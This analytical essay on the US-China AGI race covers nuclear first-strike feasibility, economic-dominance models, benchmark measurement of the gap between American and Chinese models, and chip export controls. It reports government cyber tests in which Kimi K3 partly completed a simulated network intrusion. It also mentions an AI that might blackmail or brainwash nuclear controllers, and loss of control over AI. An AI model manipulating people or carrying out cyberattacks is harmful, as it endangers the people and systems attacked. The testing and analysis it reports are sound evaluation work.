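Fearon replies that a disarming strike must destroy every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time. Suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a 99.9% chance for each target, the overall chance rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survives. The attacker also can't be sure which figure is right, because it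 can't rehearse the attack under real conditions.

The defender can make the attacker's task harder at each point:

- **Submarines and mobile launchers.** Decoys multiply the objects that an attacker has to track. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be too hard for any computer. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.
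- **Missile defence.** Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the interceptors. A state could also smuggle bombs into the enemy's country or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.
- **Command systems.** Operators can disconnect these systems from outside networks and protect radio messages with encryption and printed tables of random codes. They can also program missiles before launch so that an intruder has no later signal to hijack, though Fearon admits that this is dangerous. A cyberattack would probably disable the system only for a time, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or a change of government.

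Aschenbrenner's evidence for missile defence shows how demanding the standard is. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles, but the other three could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. But he doubts that nuclear war would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

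Fearon's case is strong against a leader who wants to be confident of success, but weaker on timing. Building decoys or replacing communications takes time, so the delays that slow an attacker also slow an unprepared defender. Fearon accepts that AGI could make present nuclear forces less secure and that a scramble to restore them would be costly and dangerous. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

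A nuclear deterrent does not protect everything a country wants. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. AGI might therefore help a country win disputes over interests its rival does not consider vital, but is unlikely to let it overthrow the rival's government.

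### Whether a head start could become economic dominance

A country might also become dominant by growing so fast that others could no longer compete. Tobias Sytsma of RAND modelled this possibility with a leader and a follower. He tracked the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they used it, and how much hardware and capital they had. When hardware is plentiful and leads would otherwise fade, the gap widens if

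βρ > λ₁λ₂

where β is how much using AI improves it, ρ is how much better AI increases its use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which leads in quality and use fade on their own. If both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With β and ρ at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the leader's advantage disappears. With both at 0.3, it is 0.09 and the advantage grows.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. A three-month head start led to a hundredfold income gap within 20 years in 39% to 46% of them, depending on how quickly investment responded. A two-year head start did so in 58% to 62%. The two sides converged in about a fifth of the simulations.

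Sytsma acknowledges that these percentages are not probabilities. In 96% of the simulations with a hundredfold gap, he had assumed that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. The model makes this assumption whenever one parameter is above zero. He drew that parameter uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of all simulations should have started with a self-reinforcing lead. With a range of −0.3 to 0.1, only a quarter would have. The model is more useful for showing which conditions matter than for estimating how likely dominance is.

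Sytsma's analysis also suggests a much slower process than Aschenbrenner's. Even when AI progress was self-reinforcing, the income gap between leader and follower took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold. The follower would have time to react but might lack the means. Once the leader was five times richer, the strongest countermeasures Sytsma tested prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the self-reinforcing cases, compared with 93% of the others. He assumed that AGI can replace any worker and operates reliably, and he left out alliances. If Fearon is right, even a hundredfold advantage in income would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

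### Whether adoption matters more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies than by inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to America's wide base of mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and new production methods into one industry after another.

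Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, apply similar reasoning to the competition with China. They divide it into five races:

- to innovate, with AGI as the goal;
- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- to spread it through the economy while managing the disruption;
- to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use;
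- to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid.

They think that the United States may be narrowly ahead in innovation but is much weaker in the other four. For example, China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and its policy of merging civilian and military technology helps it turn commercial products into weapons. They therefore think that being first to AGI would not be enough.

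CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The country that had it would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. The report considers how AGI might affect power through economic growth, influence over information, military capability, loss of control over the AI, and political upheaval. It advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if copying could erode a first mover's lead.

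Ding's theory may fit AGI less well than it fits machine tools. People had to learn to use earlier technologies, which gave countries with many trained engineers an advantage. An AI that can do most desk work could help install itself by rewriting a company's software or redesigning its production line. That would help the inventing country most if it kept its best models to itself. But AI can't remove the regulators, unions and budget committees that also slow adoption. Ding's cases unfolded over decades, so they are better evidence about a gradual arrival of AGI than about the few months after a sudden one.

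### What the American nuclear monopoly bought

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, which could not retaliate in kind, but it gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union. Soviet troops stayed in Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. He also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The monopoly may have deterred him from going further while the United States sent most of its soldiers home.

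Slow deployment was part of the reason. The United States had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and 50 at the end of 1948, probably too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. It built an overwhelming arsenal only in the early 1950s, when the Soviets already had their own bombs. American leaders also chose not to start a preventive war, and a more ruthless government might have gained more from the same lead.

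The United States misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

A lead in AGI could be worth more per month than a lead in atomic bombs, because AGI might help design its successor. It could also be easier to lose. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union needed four years longer than the United States to make a bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Stolen blueprints did not supply uranium or reactors, but someone who steals a model's weights has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. A four-month lead in AGI would be about a twelfth as long as the American lead in atomic bombs, and the country holding it would face a rival that already has nuclear weapons, unlike the Soviet Union in 1945.

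## Measuring how far apart American and Chinese models are

Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead over China at between almost nothing and eight months. Most of these estimates are defensible. They are based on tests of different Chinese models on different questions, and some give the gap as a percentage and others in months.

### Counting votes

Some of the smallest measured gaps come from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used such ratings to compare the two countries, and Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarised the result as showing that the gap had largely closed. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0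 by 2.7%.

That lead is about 39 points. If d is the difference between two ratings, the leader's expected share of the votes is

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 39, voters would prefer the American model's answer 56% of the time and the Chinese model's 44%. The percentage lead in ratings isn't meaningful, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage lead would fall to 1.6%, but the American model's share of votes would stay at 56%.

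Measured by these votes, the American lead grew over the preceding year. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had about 1,400 points and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, which implies that voters would have chosen o1 only 51% of the time.

Votes are good evidence of which chatbot people like to use, but not of how well a model does difficult work, because voters may not be able to tell which answer is better. Two models that both write a decent email will split the votes about evenly, even if only one of them can break into a computer network.

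### Pooling benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single Capabilities Index. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is estimated from its results and the difficulty of the benchmarks. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

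The average gap over three years is a poor estimate of the gap in any particular month, but it helps readers avoid judging a whole country by its latest release.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A percentage score depends on how hard the test was as well as how capable the model is. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, separates the two. In its simplest version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

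p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The analyst starts with a grid of passes and fails, then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit it. The method can put models on one scale even if they took different tests, because a 60% score on hard tasks implies more ability than a 60% score on easy ones. Epoch's index applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, so a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 and solves the task about 91% of the time.

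DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model with the closest score to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

CAISI's formula is almost the same as Arena's, but Arena's ratings predict which of two answers a person will prefer, while CAISI's predict whether a model will complete a task. Gaps of 39 points on Arena's scale and 460 on CAISI's can therefore both be accurate.

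CAISI used nine benchmarks and gave equal weight to five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%. Both scored at least 95% on all three mathematics tests. The gap was much larger on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. On a mostly private set of reasoning puzzles, they scored 79% and 46%.

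On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, the same model was eight months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

But CAISI's estimate of eight months was the lag of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's index supports that estimate, giving the model 149.2 points, just below GPT-5. The index also gave 151.0 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI had released four days earlier. An American model had first passed that level in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6's release. The two Chinese models' margins of error overlap, so it isn't certain which was better, but five months was a reasonable estimate of the lag of China's best model.

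### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. In Arena's text ranking, it had also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less.

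Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. However, the blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested cyber security, biology, very long documents or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch's early results put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

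The results indicate that Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding, but they don't show that it was close in the abilities that most worry security officials.

### Turning points into months

Even with an agreed index, a gap in months can be expressed in several ways. On Epoch's scores of 1 September, Kimi K3 had 157.3 points, which put it between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). American models had therefore reached Kimi K3's level between 4.4 and 5.3 months before its release.

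An analyst can also compare Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, with the best American model of the time, Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The American record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5.2-point lead is worth about 4.4 months of progress. Another method is to draw a smooth line through the American records and find when it reaches Kimi K3's score. It does so around 10 February, which gives a gap of 5.1 months.

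All of these methods measure past progress, but a government may care more about how long China will take to match the best existing American model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that China would match it in March 2027 if the trend in Chinese scores continued.

| Measure applied to Kimi K3 or the Chinese trend | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
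| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Epoch index, lead of best American model divided by growth rate | 4.4 |
| Epoch index, nearest American record models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch index, American trend line | 5.1 |
| Epoch index, time for China to match Mythos Preview | 11 |

The two smallest figures are scaling01's calculations from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and Chinese models do well at both. If both countries' trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on this index, but never on Epoch's.

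Kimi K3's score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the American trend line passed those levels 7.3 and 3.1 months before Kimi K3's release. With such a wide range, a difference of a month or two between published lags may not be meaningful.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. A country's lag drops when it releases a strong model, then grows by a month every month until it releases a better one. On 1 September, Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on Epoch's list, and American models had reached its level of ability between 5.9 and 6.8 months earlier. Claims that China has caught up tend to appear just after a Chinese release, when the gap is smallest.

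Measuring how long Chinese developers took to beat American records they have already beaten avoids both problems, because it involves no forecast and doesn't depend on the day of measurement. On Epoch's September scores, they took eight months to beat GPT-5 and more than nine to beat o3, but only five to beat GPT-5.3 Codex. Across the ten American models that set records between September 2024 and February 2026, the average was about six and a half months. This may prove too low, since it leaves out three later records that no Chinese model had yet beaten, one of them already six months old.

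### The joint cyber tests of Kimi K3

A week after the announcement, the British and American governments published the first official test of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks on which the model had no list of possible answers to choose from. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

One task was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with some access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The other was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

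| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (Z.ai), was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 was clearly better but still far behind the leading American models. The result in the last row is very unlikely to be due to chance. A model that could turn even 7% of such flaws into code execution would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty.

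Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best two American models completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, so these success rates are probably higher than they would be against a guarded network.

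The testers also switched off the American models' external safeguards against hacking requests. This was the right choice for comparing what the two countries can build, but it makes the results less informative about what a criminal can use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks, so it might be more useful than the American models to someone without special access.

The cyber gap looks smaller in months than in the table. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability and GPT-5.2 overall, which put it about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. These estimates are compatible with the large differences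 in July because American cyber ability rose so fast in 2026 that a model a few months behind can have none of the most dangerous skill.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did worse on hacking than on other work because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of American models, whose public versions refuse requests for help with hacking. The test results fit that explanation but cannot confirm it.

### How the measurements go wrong

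Developers can train a model on public benchmarks or on questions very like them, which raises its scores more than its ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that a subtle form of this is standard practice in the industry, and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. American companies do it too, so the practice does not necessarily make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are.

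Comparing results on public and private tests can show whether public scores overstate a model's ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, only four points below the older Opus 4.6. On the private PortBench, the gap was about 18 points. This suggests that the public score may overstate GLM-5.2's ability, but it doesn't prove it. PortBench tests rewriting whole programs rather than repairing them, and Chinese models may be worse at that task.

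Unreleased models create a different error, because nearly every lag in months is measured between release dates, and companies finish their models earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. If American companies held back their models for three months and Chinese companies for one, a five-month gap between releases would mean a seven-month gap between laboratories. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 appeared. Chinese companies may also be waiting longer than they used to. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of its cyber abilities.

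Testers may also fail to get a model's best performance, which researchers call weak elicitation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Unsuitable software or too small a computing budget can also lower scores. A tester who knows American models better than Chinese ones could therefore measure a gap that partly reflects weaker testing of the Chinese models. CAISI tries to detect such errors by reproducing some of the developer's published scores before relying on its own. This works for question-and-answer tests but is less reliable for long tasks, where results depend heavily on the model's tools.

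CAISI also has a stake in the answer. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips, and a large gap suggests that those controls are working. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed that "American AI dominates" and credited Trump's policies (CAISI).

There are still reasons to trust CAISI's measurements. Its 2026 evaluation reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that an agency trying to promote American AI would be unlikely to publish. Epoch's index, which the government does not control, showed a similar lag for that model. Moonshot and DeepSeek have a more direct financial interest in their own figures than CAISI has in its evaluations.

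The gap between open and closed models is an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States, though some writers treat them as the same. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but OpenAI has published weights too, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service. The best Chinese model is at least as good as the best Chinese open model, so comparing only open models can overstate China's lag. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. That is shorter than Epoch's seven-month average for China, though mainly because it covers a different period and matches models differently. Epoch also reported an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models, which would equal about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

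### Readings from August to December 2026

The later estimates disagree in the same way as the earlier ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 5 October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called the American lead the smallest on record. He found a gap of 3% in scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

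The 3% gap comes from LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Comparing mistakes is more informative when scores are this close to the maximum. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. The gap is still narrow, but only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and the benchmark does not test whether a model can attack a network or do a week of research.

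In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These scores don't show that the gap grew from 3 points in August to 18. They cannot be on the same scale as the August scores, because a newer Kimi model would hardly have scored 13 points lower. Ahmed also cited Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, and a fear that the lag could reach nine months. In early December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

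That is close to the average wait of the previous two years, so the best-supported conclusion is that the gap has been fairly stable and that both the July and November stories were exaggerated. A planner could use six or seven months as a central estimate for general ability and check whether a decision would change if the gap were four or nine months. For a specific danger, such as cyberattacks, testing the best models from both countries directly is more useful than any average.

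A better estimate may not settle the political argument. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, but that Americans keep describing China as catching up or winning. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

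## Measuring who can sustain a lead

In 2026, Chinese models lag American ones by six or seven months. Whether that gap grows or shrinks will depend partly on the chips, electricity, money and researchers each country can put into its next models. The United States has far more chips and money, and China has far more electricity. The best available count of researchers is too old to show which country has more.

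### Chips owned and produced

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

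Other Epoch AI figures give nearly the same Chinese share. *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts publicly alleged smuggling at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made. That implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate for all smuggling, 660,000, gives about 1.9 million, or 9% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Given the uncertainty about smuggling alone, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 14%.

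An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the United States' share at 75% and China's at 15% in March 2025. That study counted known machines rather than shipments, so the difference between the two counts is not evidence that China's share has fallen. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Chinese data of this kind as a lower bound because outsiders can verify few of the country's systems.

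The gap in new production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's average chip is equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100 and Nvidia's to about 3.9, so Huawei would produce 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Huawei made about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025. Doubling Huawei's output to account for other Chinese chipmakers would still leave China's total below 8% of Nvidia's alone.

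Epoch built the Huawei estimate by working out how much memory the company could get. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch thinks Huawei can equip 750,000 chips with slower memory, 430,000 from foreign stockpiles and earlier smuggling, 240,000 from Chinese factories and 80,000 from newly smuggled stock. The mix is partly guesswork, though the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Measuring in H100-equivalents probably overstates Huawei's usable computing power, because its software is less mature and leaves more of each chip's capacity unused.

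Epoch expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026. If Huawei could then use only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028 would raise Huawei's output that year to only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to improve its chips quickly, but Nvidia is improving too, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

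### Power, money and researchers

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips known to be available. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. In September Epoch put the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. Horinger has roughly 18% of that power but only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Older and weaker chips use more electricity for the same work.

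China has enough electricity to run its AI chips inefficiently. It generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, compared with about 4,400 in the United States. At Horinger's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, China's whole stock of 1.9 million would draw 4 gigawatts. Running constantly, it would use about 35 terawatt-hours a year, or less than 0.4% of the national supply. Electricity is a tighter constraint for American companies. Even at Colossus 2's better rate, Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 19 gigawatts, most of it in the United States, which has been slow to build power lines.

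Extra power stations are little help to a country that is short of chips, so electricity could matter more later, if China learns to make enough good ones. One contributor to a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, because by then it may have built its own advanced chipmaking machines while power shortages hold back American companies.

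American companies also have much more to spend. Chan told the committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a total of $650 billion that year, and Tom's Hardware later put the figure at about $725 billion. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year, around a tenth of the average for the four American companies. The comparison is rough because the American companies build outside the United States and buy some non-AI equipment, while Chinese state funds provide money that no company reports. One new national venture fund is worth $138 billion, though it does not invest only in AI. China's six leading AI companies also earn much less from AI, about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an Epoch AI estimate.

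The evidence on researchers is weaker. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. That figure is four years old, and many Chinese researchers work in the United States, where they add to American output. Much of the work done inside the leading companies also does not appear in conference papers. The figure suggests that China does not lack talent, but it is weaker evidence that China leads.

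### How export controls are meant to work

Of these inputs, chips are the one that Washington can most easily deny to China. The first broad rules date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. (The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.) The rules act at three points:

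- **Finished chips.** The Bureau sets limits on performance. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.
- **Memory.** In December 2024 the Bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory as well, in a package that included the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). Such rules also reach goods made abroad with American technology.
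- **Chipmaking machines.** China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older machines and print a layer in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips.

With fewer chips, a Chinese developer can run fewer experiments, do only smaller training runs and serve fewer customers, so it earns less to spend on its next model. The limits on memory and chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making its own replacements for the chips it can't buy.

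Export controls on finished chips, memory and chipmaking machines act at different speeds. A ban on finished chips stops legal sales at once, but the buyer keeps what it has already installed. Nvidia also sold China slower chips that met the first rules, such as those behind DeepSeek's R1. Controls on memory take a year or two to act. Huawei's best chip of 2025 still used stockpiled processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and the stockpiles lasted into 2026. Controls on machines take longest to act because existing factories keep running, but their effects also last longest. Epoch expects that SMIC will not get beyond 5-nanometre-class chips before the end of the decade, while TSMC moves on to much denser ones.

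### From the H20 to the Shenzhen summit

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory, to comply with the 2023 US export limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the Commerce Department required a licence for it in April 2025. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports. Nvidia reported selling no H20s in China in the quarter that covered most of the US restriction, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

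In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) had to be below 21,000, which allowed the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. An American laboratory had to test each shipment, and China could receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers had received. The government also collected a 25% tariff.

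Estimates of how many chips this might permit varied widely. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculated a maximum of about one million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered sales of three million, which would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Far fewer arrived. In July a Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence is thought to have covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several Chinese internet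 companies had about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of such sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Either Nvidia booked most of the 600,000 in another period or the number is too high.

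On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Bureau tightened the rules on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A data centre now needs a licence for its chips if it gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s. Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes the rule as covering data centres anywhere in the world, while Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as covering those inside the embargoed countries. The first account fits better with the rule's stated purpose of stopping companies from using third countries to get round the controls. Advanced chips going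 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report what they do there.

The timing seems to have had more to do with a scandal than with the summit. The previous week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down, but adds that Trump often makes such threats before meeting Xi. The day after the rule came out, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen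 even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting was friendly but left the dispute over chips unresolved.

### What a given number of chips could train

These quantities mean little until someone converts them into training runs. An H200 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations a second. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and do useful work 40% of the time, they perform

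100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

The largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate by September 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. One company's full allowance could therefore match it in just under five months. H100s do arithmetic at the same speed as the chips in that allowance, so the same calculation applies to the smuggling estimate.

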